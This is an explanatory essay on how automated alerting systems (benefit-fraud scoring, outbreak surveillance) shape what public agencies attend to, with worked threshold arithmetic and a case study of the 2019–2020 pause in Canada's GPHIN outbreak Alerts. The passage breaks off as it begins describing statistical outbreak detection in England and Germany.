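# How Automated Alerting Systems Set the Agenda of Public Agencies

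## How an automatic alert decides what officials look at

Public agencies have more records than their staff could read, so they use automated alerting systems to pick out the few that someone should examine. Health departments run programs that scan case reports for unusual clusters of illness. Tax and benefit offices score returns and claims for signs of error or fraud. Railways place heat sensors beside the track to catch failing wheel bearings, and some police forces use microphones to detect gunfire. These systems all produce alerts, which are notices that a case or event deserves attention. A system may issue an alert automatically or propose it for a person to release.

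When a system sends an alert, a person usually decides whether to open an investigation, close a restaurant or stop a train. But somebody else has already determined which cases reach that person by picking the data, defining what the system should find and setting the score at which an alert goes out. Changing any of these is called tuning, and it changes what an agency pays attention to, even when nobody describes it that way. Political scientists call this kind of influence agenda-setting power, the ability to determine which problems decision-makers consider, as distinct from the ability to decide what to do about them.

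### The path of a single alert

A fraudulent claim submitted to a benefits office has to pass through several stages before anyone acts on it, and it can drop out at any of them.

An automatic alert begins with a record, which contains what the agency's form asked for and whatever the agency can match from other files, such as payroll data. If someone commits fraud by hiding a cash job that appears in no file, their record looks exactly like an honest one, and nothing later in the process can reveal the difference. Some cases never become records. For example, a disease-surveillance program that uses hospital reports has no entry for a patient who stayed at home.

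A program then turns the record into a score. What the score measures depends on the system's objective, the quantity its designers built it to find or predict, and two reasonable objectives can rank the same cases in opposite order. For example, one claim might have a 90% chance of a $50 overpayment and another a 10% chance of a $20,000 overpayment. A system that predicts errors ranks the first claim higher, while one that predicts money lost ranks the second higher, because the expected losses are $45 and $2,000.

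The system then compares the score with a threshold and issues an alert only if the score reaches it. The office pays claims that score just below the threshold, like those with no sign of fraud, without any staff member seeing them.

Claims that clear the threshold wait in a queue, which usually exceeds review capacity, the number of alerts that staff can examine properly in a given time. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) models an agency that ranks cases into categories and serves the categories strictly in order. The model concerns people who need scarce public resources, but review slots run out in the same way. Suppose there are 100 slots, 80 cases in the top category and 40 in the next. Everyone in the top category gets a slot, each of the 40 has a 50% chance, and lower categories have none. If ten more cases enter the top category, the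 chance for the 40 falls to 25%, though nothing about those 40 has changed. Moon and Guha also show that the relative gap between groups' chances can grow without limit as the budget shrinks. An agency can soften this by giving each category a fixed share of the slots, but then some high-ranked cases go unread.

A reviewer may or may not then open the alert. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the route from score to service as a funnel in which people respond to alerts only some of the time and also act on cases that no alert pointed to. For example, patients ignore reminders and advisers skip follow-up calls. Reviewers who have seen many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, an effect that has been measured in experiments. A reviewer who does open the fraudulent claim may lack the time or the documents to see what is wrong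 with it. If she does see the problem, she has to escalate the claim to someone with the authority to stop the payment, who may have other priorities.

When a reviewer closes an alert, an auditor can find the record later, but a claim that scored too low to trigger an alert looks like the honest claims around it. So an agency can readily report how many of its alerts proved correct, but usually can't report how many problems it missed. To learn that, it would have to spend staff time examining claims that the system did not flag, most of which are fine. Outsiders know even less. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that the public's welfare depends on how agencies set criteria and manage errors, yet the public typically sees only the outputs.

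### Keeping matters off the agenda

The idea that power can work by keeping questions from coming up is much older than alerting software. In the 1950s, sociologists who studied American towns kept finding that a small elite ran them, while political scientists kept finding that power was spread widely. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that each group's methods predetermined its conclusions. The political scientists, most prominently Robert Dahl, looked at concrete decisions and asked who got their way. That method identifies people who win votes but misses those who sustain the values and rules of procedure that "keep certain issues out of the public domain".

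Bachrach and Baratz's best illustration comes from Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut, where a citizens' commission had never vetoed a proposal from the mayor. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might as plausibly have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose, and a record of decisions can't show which explanation is right.

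A year later, in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) named the practice nondecision-making and defined it as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, institutions and procedures. An alert threshold is an imperfect example of such a procedure. The article holds that A has power over B only if the two are in conflict, B knows what A expects, and B complies for fear of losing something. An official who opens her queue has not given in to anyone, because nobody threatened her and she doesn't know what the threshold left out. By the article's terms this is closer to manipulation, which Bachrach and Baratz class with force because it leaves its subject no choice.

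A footnote in the 1962 article allows for a subtler domination by people who are "not conscious of it themselves", because nobody has ever seriously challenged their position. That is a fair description of an engineer who leaves a supplier's default value in place.

*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticised this breadth, objecting that the theory fails to separate nondecisions that result from covert control from those that result from a general "mobilization of bias", meaning the way an organisation's ordinary rules favour some issues over others. The two are hard to tell apart in town politics. They are easier to tell apart in an automated system if the agency logs changes to its alert thresholds, because an investigator can see whether somebody raised a threshold to keep a class of cases away from staff or whether nobody ever changed it. The distinction matters because the two situations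 need different remedies, even though the effect on the cases is the same.

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1971 essay on organisations that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Attention therefore becomes scarce when information is plentiful, just as lettuce becomes scarce when there are many rabbits. *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, quotes the essay at length. Simon concluded that a new computer or office unit reduces the load on everyone else only if it absorbs more of the information they used to receive than it produces.

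An alerting system can appear to pass this test and still fail it. A program that reduces a million claims to 57,500 alerts has filtered out 94% of them. But if staff could only ever read 20,000 claims, they were never reading the full million, and the program now gives them nearly three times as many alerts as they can read. Simon also pointed out that the burden of information falls mostly on its recipients, so whoever runs the program has little reason of their own to keep the alerts few.

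Governments face the same shortage of attention on a larger scale. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) define agenda setting as the process of prioritising information for action and allocating attention to some problems rather than others. They argue that American policymakers have too much information and that the hard task is sifting it, whereas economists tend to treat information as a scarce good that somebody must pay for. Signals from the outside world are uncertain (perhaps nothing has changed) and ambiguous (perhaps the change means something else). Governments respond to them disproportionately, neglecting a problem for years and then changing policy abruptly.

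Jones and Baumgartner think the lurches happen only partly because a signal grows until nobody can ignore it. Governments also overreact to vague signals, and the threshold for action moves. A signal that would prompt action when few issues compete for attention may not do so when the agenda is crowded, and interest groups or a change of ruling party can also shift the threshold.

An automated system fixes the threshold for an alert, at least for one kind of signal. The same score triggers the same alert in a quiet week and in the middle of a strike. This makes alerting more consistent, though alerts still compete for officials' attention once they reach the queue. Automation also fixes the answer to what Jones and Baumgartner call the index construction problem, which is how to weigh many sources of information against one another. In politics, argument can change the weights. Nuclear power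 stood for progress in the 1950s, but by the 1960s it had become a question of environmental danger, workplace safety and weapons proliferation, partly because its opponents kept raising considerations that others had ignored. In an automated score, a factor with a weight of zero stays at zero, whatever the arguments for it, until somebody with access to the settings changes it.

Automatic alerts affect which problems an agency believes exist. The Comparative Agendas Project, which collects research on what governments attend to, describes a "paradox of search" from Baumgartner and Jones's book *The Politics of Information*. Policymakers who don't look for problems won't find them, while those who search thoroughly will almost certainly find new ones, each a possible reason for a new government program. Alerting systems make searching easier, but only for the problems their designers had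 in mind. A benefits office with a good model of fraud and no model of wrongly refused claims will find a lot of fraud but may miss the wrongly refused claims. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), a guide for organisations that build such models, places agenda-setting power at the start of a project, when people choose whether to build a model and for which problem.

Legislators cannot watch every agency they have created. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways of coping. In "police patrol" oversight, members of Congress read documents, commission studies and hold hearings to look for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures, such as access to information and the right to challenge an agency in court, that let citizens and interest groups watch agencies and complain. According to the summary in Magazinnik's lecture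 slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process* (2020), legislators who want re-election will prefer fire alarms because complaints reveal what constituents care about and the complainants do the monitoring. The optimistic conclusion is that Congress keeps close control of the bureaucracy with almost no effort.

Automatic alerts fall on both sides of this distinction. A scoring program checks every case continuously, as a patrol would, while the official waits for a notice, as a fire station would. But the alert doesn't depend on a person with a grievance. In the 1984 account, somebody who minds about a harm decides to report it, so each alarm carries some information about what citizens object to. With an automatic alert, whoever tuned the system decided in advance, for everybody, what was worth reporting. Magazinnik also reports an objection from the political scientist Rachel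 Potter, who argues that agencies do not passively submit to procedures but use the advantage of moving first to write rules that favour them. An agency that sets the thresholds for its own alarms has a strong form of that advantage.

### Counting false alarms and misses

A few rates determine how much a threshold hides. A false alarm is an alert about something that is not the problem the agency is looking for. A miss is a real problem that triggers no alert. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that trigger an alert, and precision is the share of alerts that point to real problems. People often confuse the two. The gap between them depends on the base rate, which is how common the problem is among everything the system examines.

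Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 10,000 (1%) are fraudulent. Its staff can review 20,000 claims and, for simplicity, recognise every fraudulent claim they review. The office can choose between a loose threshold, which flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones, and a strict threshold, which flags 50% of fraudulent claims and 1% of honest ones.

Suppose an alert system screens one million claims, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. If it catches 8,000 of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims, it also produces 49,500 false alarms. Only 14% of its flags are correct.

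| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 49,500 | 9,900 |
| All flags | 57,500 | 14,900 |
| Precision | 14% | 34% |
| Flags that staff review | 20,000 | 14,900 |
| Frauds found | about 2,800 | 5,000 |
| Frauds flagged but never reviewed | about 5,200 | 0 |
| Frauds never flagged | 2,000 | 5,000 |

If staff review 20,000 randomly chosen flags under the loose threshold, they find about 2,800 frauds and put roughly 17,200 honest claimants through a review. The strict threshold is less sensitive, but staff can review every flag it produces, so they find 5,000 frauds and review only 9,900 honest claimants. Either threshold is much better than no system, since 20,000 reviews of randomly chosen claims would find about 200 frauds.

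Under the strict threshold, staff never see the other 5,000 frauds, which are half of the total. These are the frauds whose records look most like honest ones. If the designers worked mainly from one type of fraud, the missed cases will tend to be other types. Staff who clear their queue every month have no particular reason to suspect that these cases exist.

The comparison changes if staff review the highest-scoring claims first. Under the loose threshold, they then start with the same 14,900 claims that the strict one would have flagged, which leaves 5,100 reviews for claims between the two thresholds. Of the 42,600 flagged claims in that range, 3,000, or about 7%, are fraudulent. Staff therefore find about 360 more frauds in the extra reviews, for a total near 5,400. So the order of the queue, which few people would think of as a policy, matters at least as much here as the threshold.

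The office could also use those 5,100 reviews to check a random sample of the claims that the strict threshold left unflagged. It would find about 26 frauds. Scaled up to all 985,100 unflagged claims, that rate gives about 5,000 frauds, so the office would know for the first time roughly how much it was missing. A manager whose targets reward detected fraud will not choose this option, because the reviews themselves find so little.

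Precision also depends on how common fraud is. If the share of fraudulent claims fell from 1% to 0.1% and the system stayed the same, only 800 of the loose threshold's 50,750 alerts would be frauds, a precision under 2%. The strict threshold's precision would be about 5%. The program would still distinguish fraudulent claims from honest ones as well as before, but reviewers would find it nearly useless.

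Chan and colleagues model how the alert threshold should depend on capacity. In their worked example, 100 people each ask for a service with probability 0.1, or 0.6 if an alert prompts them. Flagging the top 40% by score yields 30 requests on average. If the service has 40 places, ten stay empty, and the planner should flag the top 60%. If it has only ten places and hands them out at random among those who ask, weaker cases crowd out stronger ones, and the planner should flag the top 30%. Matching requests to places would be a mistake in this second case, because the planner would get an average of ten requests only by flagging nobody, which makes no use of the scores.

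They then simulated a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with data from eight hospitals in the NewYork-Presbyterian system. Commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit of the best threshold. A model that scored lower on a standard measure of accuracy outperformed its rival by up to 22.8% when each ran at its own best threshold. These percentages come from one simulation of hospital care and can't be assumed to hold for benefit claims. The dependence on capacity does apply to benefit claims, because there too only a limited number of people can act on the flags.

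An agency with too few reviewers may therefore gain more from adding reviewers than from buying a better model. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) proves a version of this for programs that screen a population for its neediest members. In such programs, expanding screening capacity does far more good than improving the predictions when capacity is very small and the predictions already have some value.

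### What a miss is worth

None of this arithmetic fixes the right threshold, because it counts errors without saying how bad they are. Decision theory supplies a rule for that. Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. If the office flags the claim, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it lets the claim through, its expected cost is p × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper course when p × C_miss exceeds (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

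p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is β times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + β). When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the usual default, which *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) aims to replace for analysts who sort warnings of computer intrusions. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) explains a ratio of four as a willingness to accept four false alarms to avoid one miss, which puts the threshold at 20%. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) suggests that an unnoticed collision might count as ten times worse than a false alarm, which gives about 9%. At a ratio of twenty, the threshold is 1/21, a little under 5%.

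Someone who judges a miss to be twenty times as bad as a false alarm should therefore want an alert even on a claim that is 95% likely to be honest. With that weighting, the 5% chance of a miss outweighs the 95% chance of a false alarm.

A miss can also count for less than a false positive. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026), on the allocation of donated kidneys, derives the same formula and reports results with a miss counting half as much as a false positive, which raises the threshold to two-thirds. It evaluates its policies at seven ratios, fixed in advance, from 0.1 to 9. Testing several ratios is sensible when reasonable people disagree about how much each error matters, but an agency running a live system has to issue alerts at a particular threshold.

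In the claims example, moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches 3,000 more frauds and flags 39,600 more honest claims, or 13.2 false alarms for each extra fraud caught. If review capacity is not a constraint, an official who thinks a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the loose threshold, and one who thinks it is ten times as bad should prefer the strict one. They can disagree about the threshold even if they agree about every fact, including how well the program works.

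The rule requires the score to be a calibrated probability, meaning that about one in twenty claims scored at 5% really is fraudulent, but many scores only rank claims. The formula also has no term for review capacity, which is why Chan and colleagues find that thresholds chosen on predictive grounds alone are generally not the best ones. Setting the ratio is a harder problem. A miss might lose money or, in an outbreak, lives. A false alarm takes up an hour of a reviewer's time, which the agency notices, and may leave an honest claimant without income for a month, which the agency may not notice. Data on past claims cannot settle how many of those months are worth accepting to catch one fraud. That is a value judgement, so the threshold is a policy choice even when a technician sets it. Lawyers and officials dispute who has the authority to make that choice.

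Even if an agency never discusses how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, the number of cases it reviews implies a ratio. If the benefits office reviews claims in order of score and stops after 20,000, the next claim has about a 7% chance of being fraudulent, so the office is acting as though a miss were at most 13 times as bad as a false alarm. If the finance ministry then halves the review staff, the office stops after 10,000 claims, where roughly one in three is fraudulent, and the implied ratio falls to about two. This happens without anyone changing their mind about fraud or honest claimants, and the software's threshold may not have changed either.

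## Canada's pandemic warning network and the alerts that stopped

In early 2019, managers at the Public Health Agency of Canada began requiring higher-level approval before staff could email a warning about an outbreak abroad. The software kept collecting news reports and analysts kept reading them, but the warnings almost stopped. The agency had sent between 21 and 90 warnings in most years of the previous decade. It sent one in 2019 and two in 2020, none of them about COVID-19.

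The warnings came from the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a small team inside the Public Health Agency of Canada that watches the world's news for signs of disease and other health threats. In November 2020 the health minister, Patty Hajdu, asked an independent three-person panel to review how the network worked and what part it had played in Canada's early response to the pandemic. The panel gave its first findings in the agency's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021).

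### From 7,000 articles to one email

GPHIN uses event-based surveillance, which means searching news stories, rumours and other reports for events that could endanger public health. The older method, indicator-based surveillance, collects structured data such as case counts, which statisticians can check for unusual rises. Case counts are more reliable, but they arrive slowly and depend on governments being able to count the sick and willing to publish the numbers. A local newspaper may report a cluster of deaths before any ministry does.

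The idea for the network came from an outbreak of pneumonic plague in Surat, India, in 1994, which much of the world learned about from television. Canada's health department and the World Health Organization (WHO) started a prototype in 1997. At the time, WHO could act only on what governments officially told it. Revised International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, allow WHO to ask a government about an unofficial report, so an article that GPHIN picks up can now lead to a formal inquiry.

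Analysts make the first selection when they write the search queries, which run mainly on Factiva, a commercial news database owned by Dow Jones. Factiva supplies 84% of the articles and costs the agency C$1.8 million every two years. Most of the rest come from the feeds of health bodies and news organisations. Together, these sources bring in about 7,000 articles a day.

Software then groups near-identical articles, sorts them by subject, translates those not in English and gives each a relevance score. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021) gives the example of "Bieber Fever" spreading along a concert route, which the software should recognise and remove. Articles that score above an upper threshold go straight into GPHIN's database, and those below a lower threshold are discarded. Analysts read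 those in between, about 3,500 articles a day. Neither of the panel's reports gives the threshold scores or estimates how many relevant articles the lower one excludes.

GPHIN had eleven analysts at the time of the review, working in nine languages. If all of them had worked every day, each would have had about 320 articles a day to read.

| Stage | Volume | Who or what selects | Who sees the result |
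|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | about 7,000 a day | analysts' search queries | nobody yet |
| Manual review | about 3,500 a day | relevance score | GPHIN analysts |
| Database | 1,000 to 1,500 a day | mostly analysts | just under 1,000 subscribers, 54% of them abroad |
| Daily Report | 5 to 10 a day | analysts, then a duty officer and a senior epidemiologist | just under 500 officials, all in Canada |
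| Alert | 21 to 90 in most years | analysts propose, a manager approves | 982 subscribers, more than half of them abroad |

A GPHIN Alert is an email with a link to one article about an event outside Canada. The capital letter distinguishes it from an "alert" in WHO's guidance, which is an event that has been verified and assessed for risk and that requires action. By WHO's definition, GPHIN's Alerts are only "signals". GPHIN had been sending them for more than a decade when WHO published that definition in 2014.

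Canadian and foreign officials receive different products from the network. A federal epidemiologist in Ottawa automatically gets the Daily Report at 8:30 every morning. A health official in another country can log in and search the database, but a useful search generally requires a specific question, and officials cannot search for a disease they have not heard of. The Alert is the only GPHIN product that foreign officials receive without asking.

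### Who adjusts the filter

Analysts operate most of the system's controls. They refine the Factiva queries and add new terms, such as "COVID", to the software's vocabulary as they appear. They also label articles, and developers use the labels to train the algorithms to predict the label that an expert GPHIN analyst would apply. Stories of a kind that analysts have habitually passed over will therefore tend to score low, and once they score low enough, no analyst will see them to reconsider. One expert told the panel that the analysts' approach to labelling could benefit from clear documentation.

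Other teams in the agency, such as those that follow a particular disease, can also work with the analysts on new search terms, but this happened ad hoc, and the panel suspected that some teams didn't know they could. Of the agency's 82 surveillance systems, GPHIN was the only one in the emergency branch.

Private firms had developed GPHIN's software since 2002, and when Open Text bought one of them in 2010, it acquired the platform and its intellectual property. Changes then had to go through the contractor, which made them slow and expensive. The agency took the system back with the help of the National Research Council, a federal research body, in a project that ran from 2015 to 2019 and cost C$7.9 million.

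The council told the panel that it had made hundreds of fixes and improvements to GPHIN's code, but that the agency had moved none of them onto the live system since autumn 2018. The agency explained that it was planning to move GPHIN to new servers, and that the pandemic had delayed the move because it would take the network offline for about five business days. The panel was unconvinced because the problems predated the pandemic. Analysts said that the platform froze and crashed, and that its search function had difficulty reproducing its own results. The team had been without a technical adviser since the last one left in 2017. GPHIN ran on 2018 software through the first year of COVID-19 because of what looked, from inside the agency, like an IT scheduling problem.

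### How the Alerts stopped

The number of Alerts had always followed events. GPHIN sent 887 in 2009, largely about the H1N1 influenza pandemic, and 198 in 2013, the year of the H7N9 bird flu outbreak. A quiet year might explain a low figure in 2019, but 2020 is much harder to explain that way, because GPHIN sent no Alerts about a pandemic far worse than H1N1. Part of the reason may be that Alerts had a different purpose by then. The procedures that the agency wrote later that year allow it to send none when WHO has already verified an event, and WHO notified governments about Wuhan on 5 January. But this can't explain why GPHIN sent no Alert in the days before.

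The panel had a minister's mandate, access to internal documents and more than 55 interviewees. It concluded that "some form of direction was given to pause the Alert process" and that somebody had raised the level of approval and later lowered it. In its interim report, the panel said it had seen no written documentation of when this happened, who asked for it or why. By its final report, it had established that approval had moved up to a Vice President in early 2019, and it had read emails from early April 2019 in which analysts and managers discussed the coming change and how they might carry it out. It still had not found anything it could call formal direction.

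Some Alerts that analysts recommended did not go out, and the panel learned the details of three. Analysts withdrew one while it awaited approval because new information called the report into question. Another became unnecessary when local health authorities reported the event themselves. Defenders of the higher approval level could fairly cite these two cases, since the wait did some good, or at least no harm. A Director General stopped the third without giving a reason, so nobody can judge that case.

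Managers' worries about Alerts might explain the change, though the panel did not establish that they caused it. Some senior leaders feared that foreign readers would take an Alert for the Canadian government's official position on events in another country. A few people thought some Alerts had been premature or unnecessary. Some of the senior managers directly responsible for GPHIN could not describe what Alerts were for or who received them. Turnover among those managers had been high for five years, and fewer of them than before had a background in public health.

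The fear of being misread was reasonable in one respect. If an Alert turned out to be false, Canadian subscribers could learn so from the Daily Report, but foreign subscribers got no correction unless they looked for one. A false alarm about another country's outbreak, sent by a government agency under the heading "Alert", could sit uncorrected in several hundred foreign inboxes. The agency could have solved this by sending corrections, which the panel recommended it consider. Holding back the Alerts also prevented uncorrected false alarms, but it withheld the true warnings as well.

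Most of the experts the panel consulted thought it far worse to miss the signal that leads to the next pandemic than to receive some that come to nothing. Managers who feared a diplomatic incident gave more weight to the harm from false alarms. Officials could have debated this trade-off and recorded their conclusion, but the agency instead moved the decision to issue Alerts up to a Vice President. This raises the threshold for an Alert without changing any number in the software, because a Vice President has less time to consider an Alert and more to lose by approving a bad one.

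It is also unclear how much of the fall came from refusals, because the panel did not publish a count of the Alerts that analysts proposed. Analysts may have stopped proposing some warnings because they no longer thought it worthwhile. The panel recorded that the change caused the team "significant distress" and that its effect was still apparent two years later. Analysts also said they felt less free than before to exchange information informally with colleagues abroad, which would have been the obvious way around a blocked Alert.

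### Did the pause delay Canada's response to COVID-19?

*Why Canada Was So Late to Meet the Pandemic Risk* (Kilian, 2021), published on the Canadian news site The Tyee soon after the final report appeared, listed the "mysteriously downgraded alert process" among the failures behind Canada's slow response. The panel's timeline can be used to test that claim fairly precisely.

The GPHIN analyst on duty found the first reports of pneumonia in Wuhan at 10:30 p.m. Ottawa time on 30 December 2019. The next morning's Daily Report included them. On 1 January, a holiday with no Daily Report, GPHIN's management sent a Special Report on the outbreak. Shortly after nine that morning, the agency's president, Tina Namiesniowski, and the chief public health officer, Theresa Tam, acted on it. Namiesniowski informed the minister's office and other departments. Tam notified the chief medical officers of the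 provinces and territories on 2 January, and the agency asked WHO for more information on 3 January.

The panel saw no evidence that GPHIN could have found the outbreak earlier. ProMED, a volunteer-run service that circulates outbreak reports, and BlueDot, a Canadian company, picked it up on the same day. GPHIN's analysts also searched the previous months of data for anything they had missed and found nothing. They were checking their own work and could search only the information available to them, but the agreement between separate systems makes a long-overlooked signal unlikely.

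Alerts go to Canadian subscribers as well as foreign ones, so one sent on the night of 30 December might have reached the agency's leaders sooner than the Special Report did. The leaders acted about 34 hours after the analyst's discovery, so the missing Alert delayed action inside Canada by at most that long. The delay was probably shorter, because the Daily Report had gone to some 359 people in the agency ten hours after the discovery. The chief medical officers first met about the outbreak on 14 January, twelve days after Tam notified them. Tam first spoke about it in public on 20 January, and Canada confirmed its first case on 25 January. The missing Alert therefore explains little of this timeline.

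Foreign subscribers do not get GPHIN's Daily Report, and GPHIN sent no Alert, so some governments received no early signal directly from Canada, as the panel concluded. Kilian missed this and wrote that GPHIN sent its international readers daily reports. The effect of the missing Alert is uncertain. A health ministry that read ProMED, which has nearly 80,000 subscribers, would have known within hours. A ministry that relied on Canada's emails would have had to wait for WHO, whose first notice went up on a secure site on 5 January. The panel did not identify any country in that position.

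The evidence suggests that Canada's shortcomings came after the news arrived. GPHIN only passes on articles, and other teams must assess how likely a disease is to spread and what it would do if it reached Canada. The Auditor General examined those assessments in a 2021 report on pandemic preparedness. According to the panel's final report, the audit found that the agency's first assessments of the new disease did not consider the pandemic risk or its potential impact. The audit recommended that the agency strengthen its process for making credible and timely assessments. Tam accepted that there was room to improve.

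A 2008 Auditor General's report had called for integrated risk assessment, and the response to it promised a framework by 2009. In 2021 the panel found that the agency still had no single approach and no team to coordinate the ones in use. Responsibility for an assessment depended on the disease or on how it spread. The panel warned that when neither is known, as in the first days of a new pneumonia, the work may not go to the right people and critical time may be lost. A medical officer on call used to cover such cases, but the agency had ended that programme. The panel presented this as a general gap and did not say whether it affected the handling of the Wuhan reports.

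Better organisation might not have helped Canada assess the outbreak more accurately. Kilian quotes the first assessment by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the European Union's agency for infectious disease, dated 9 January 2020. The ECDC had the risk-assessment staff that Canada lacked, but it rated the likelihood of the disease reaching the EU as low because nobody had yet reported spread between people. Kilian thinks nobody could have done better at the time. If so, another Alert about the same few articles would have changed very little in Ottawa.

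### Written rules, and GPHIN since the review

GPHIN had been sending Alerts for about twenty years before the agency wrote down how to do it. The procedures date from autumn 2020, when the review was about to begin. Analysts on shift first discuss a report with the senior epidemiologist, using four questions adapted from the International Health Regulations:

- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
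- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Analysts also consider whether the source is credible, whether the cause is unknown, how much of the population the event could affect and whether effective control measures exist. An analyst then justifies the Alert to the Director of the Office of Situational Awareness, who decides whether to approve it.

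The panel praised these rules for making clear who decides, and suggested that the agency consider letting GPHIN's own manager approve Alerts. The questions have no score or minimum number of yes answers, so they leave room for judgement, which is probably unavoidable for events that nobody has seen before. Unfortunately, the justification is verbal, so if a Director refuses an Alert, a future reviewer could face the same lack of records that this panel did.

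The panel's 36 recommendations included creating a Risk Assessment Office to take up GPHIN's signals, adding a new technical adviser, promptly installing the pending software fixes and keeping Alerts as a core function. In testimony after the review, reproduced on openparliament.ca, an agency official told members of parliament that the agency had streamlined its decisions on Alerts and was working on the terminology with international colleagues. The official did not say in that answer how many Alerts had gone out under the new arrangements, which would be the simplest evidence of whether the pause is over.

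### Machines that read the outbreak news

GPHIN's choices also affect what other countries see. In 2021 it supplied about 20% of the input to Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), the platform on which WHO and its member states sift public reports for health threats. GPHIN had also shared its sorting algorithms with WHO. The panel judged that no other jurisdiction could then replace the Canadian analysts' skill in refining the raw Factiva feed. So if an analyst in Ottawa left out a search term, ministries that had never dealt with Canada could miss the reports it would have found.

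EIOS has since grown, and more than 125 member states and 30 organisations now use it to scan thousands of public sources in real time with artificial intelligence, according to allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks* (2026), a reprint of a WHO press release. The platform belongs to the WHO Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence, which WHO set up in 2021 with German money. In October 2026, WHO launched a five-year strategy for the Hub, with the goal that by 2030 every country will be able to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance (WHO, 2026).

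More than 24 hours passed between GPHIN's discovery of the Wuhan reports and the first action by the agency's leaders, even though the system was working as intended. At the time of the review, GPHIN's analysts worked until midnight on Fridays and returned at two on Sunday afternoon, so an article that arrived in between could wait up to 38 hours for a human reader. Software could close that gap, but it can't shorten the time before anyone writes about an outbreak, which may be the longest delay. Paudyal, Deschinkel and colleagues, computer scientists in France, note that official tracking of animal diseases that can infect people typically runs about two weeks behind the biological start of an outbreak. To look for earlier signs, they had a language model, a program that reads and writes text, classify more than 85,000 news articles from 28 European countries.

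Language models can do more than GPHIN's older software, which sorts articles by keywords and subject categories and leaves the details to an analyst. A language model can extract the disease, place, date and number of cases from a report and put them in a table. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has worked on this since early 2024. In *Epidemic Information Extraction for Event-Based Surveillance using Large Language Models*, Consoli, Markov and colleagues (2024) tested several models on ProMED posts and on WHO's Disease Outbreak News, a series of public bulletins. They improved the results with in-context learning, which means putting worked examples in the model's instructions. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025), from the same centre, combined several models to extract data from the WHO bulletins. The centre's technical report *The Digital Health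 Perspectives* describes the same approach applied to sources within EIOS.

The Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), published in August, describes the centre's latest study, which it calls exploratory. The study found that AI can help to pull together scattered information about outbreaks faster than manual review, but the centre insists on human oversight before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance. The summary of the findings gives no error rates, and speed is of limited value to a health ministry that does not know what the tool leaves out.

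*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) measures an AI model's errors, though on scientific papers, which are more orderly than news. In the study, gpt-oss-120b, a freely available OpenAI model that is weaker than the best models of late 2026, listed the outbreaks described in papers on two diseases. For Lassa fever, it found every outbreak, and 83% of its entries were correct. For Zika, it found 45% of the outbreaks, and 49% of its entries were correct. It named the country correctly every time for both diseases, so a reader who checked only the countries would have found no errors. The same model with the same instructions can evidently be dependable for one disease and poor for another, and an agency would learn this only by testing it on each disease.

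Such systems are already spreading. *Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good* (2026), a blog post that followed a briefing to the Philippine health ministry, says that generative AI is in active use across epidemic intelligence, with people still involved. European countries are also about to get Epi+, a new multilingual event-based platform. According to ECDC's *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026), nine pilot countries will start using it in 2027, and 40 epidemiologists and technical experts trained for it in Rome in November.

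How well human review protects against a model's errors depends on where in the process it happens. Suppose a set of documents describes 100 Zika outbreaks and a model performs on them as gpt-oss-120b did. It would list about 92 outbreaks, 45 of them real. A careful epidemiologist who checked the whole list against the documents it cites could remove the 47 wrong entries, but she would miss the other 55 outbreaks because they are not on the list.

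## Statistical outbreak alerts in England and Germany

GPHIN's analysts look for outbreaks in the news. Health agencies also look for them in counts, such as last week's number of laboratory-confirmed salmonella infections or of calls to a medical helpline about fever. Because 20 cases in a week may be normal for one disease and alarming for another, a statistical alerting system estimates how many cases to expect and issues an alert when the actual number is too far above that. England has run such a system since the early 1990s and Germany since the early 2000s. Staff in both countries discard most of the alerts.

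### From a case count to an alert

In 1996 the statistician Paddy Farrington and colleagues published the method on which England's laboratory system runs. Austria, Denmark and Germany now use a revised version of it too, according to a survey of European health institutes by vom Felde genannt Imbusch, Vietor and colleagues (2026), *Requirements and Implementation Challenges of Automated Outbreak Detection Systems*. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, describe how it works. Every week, the program takes these steps for each disease:

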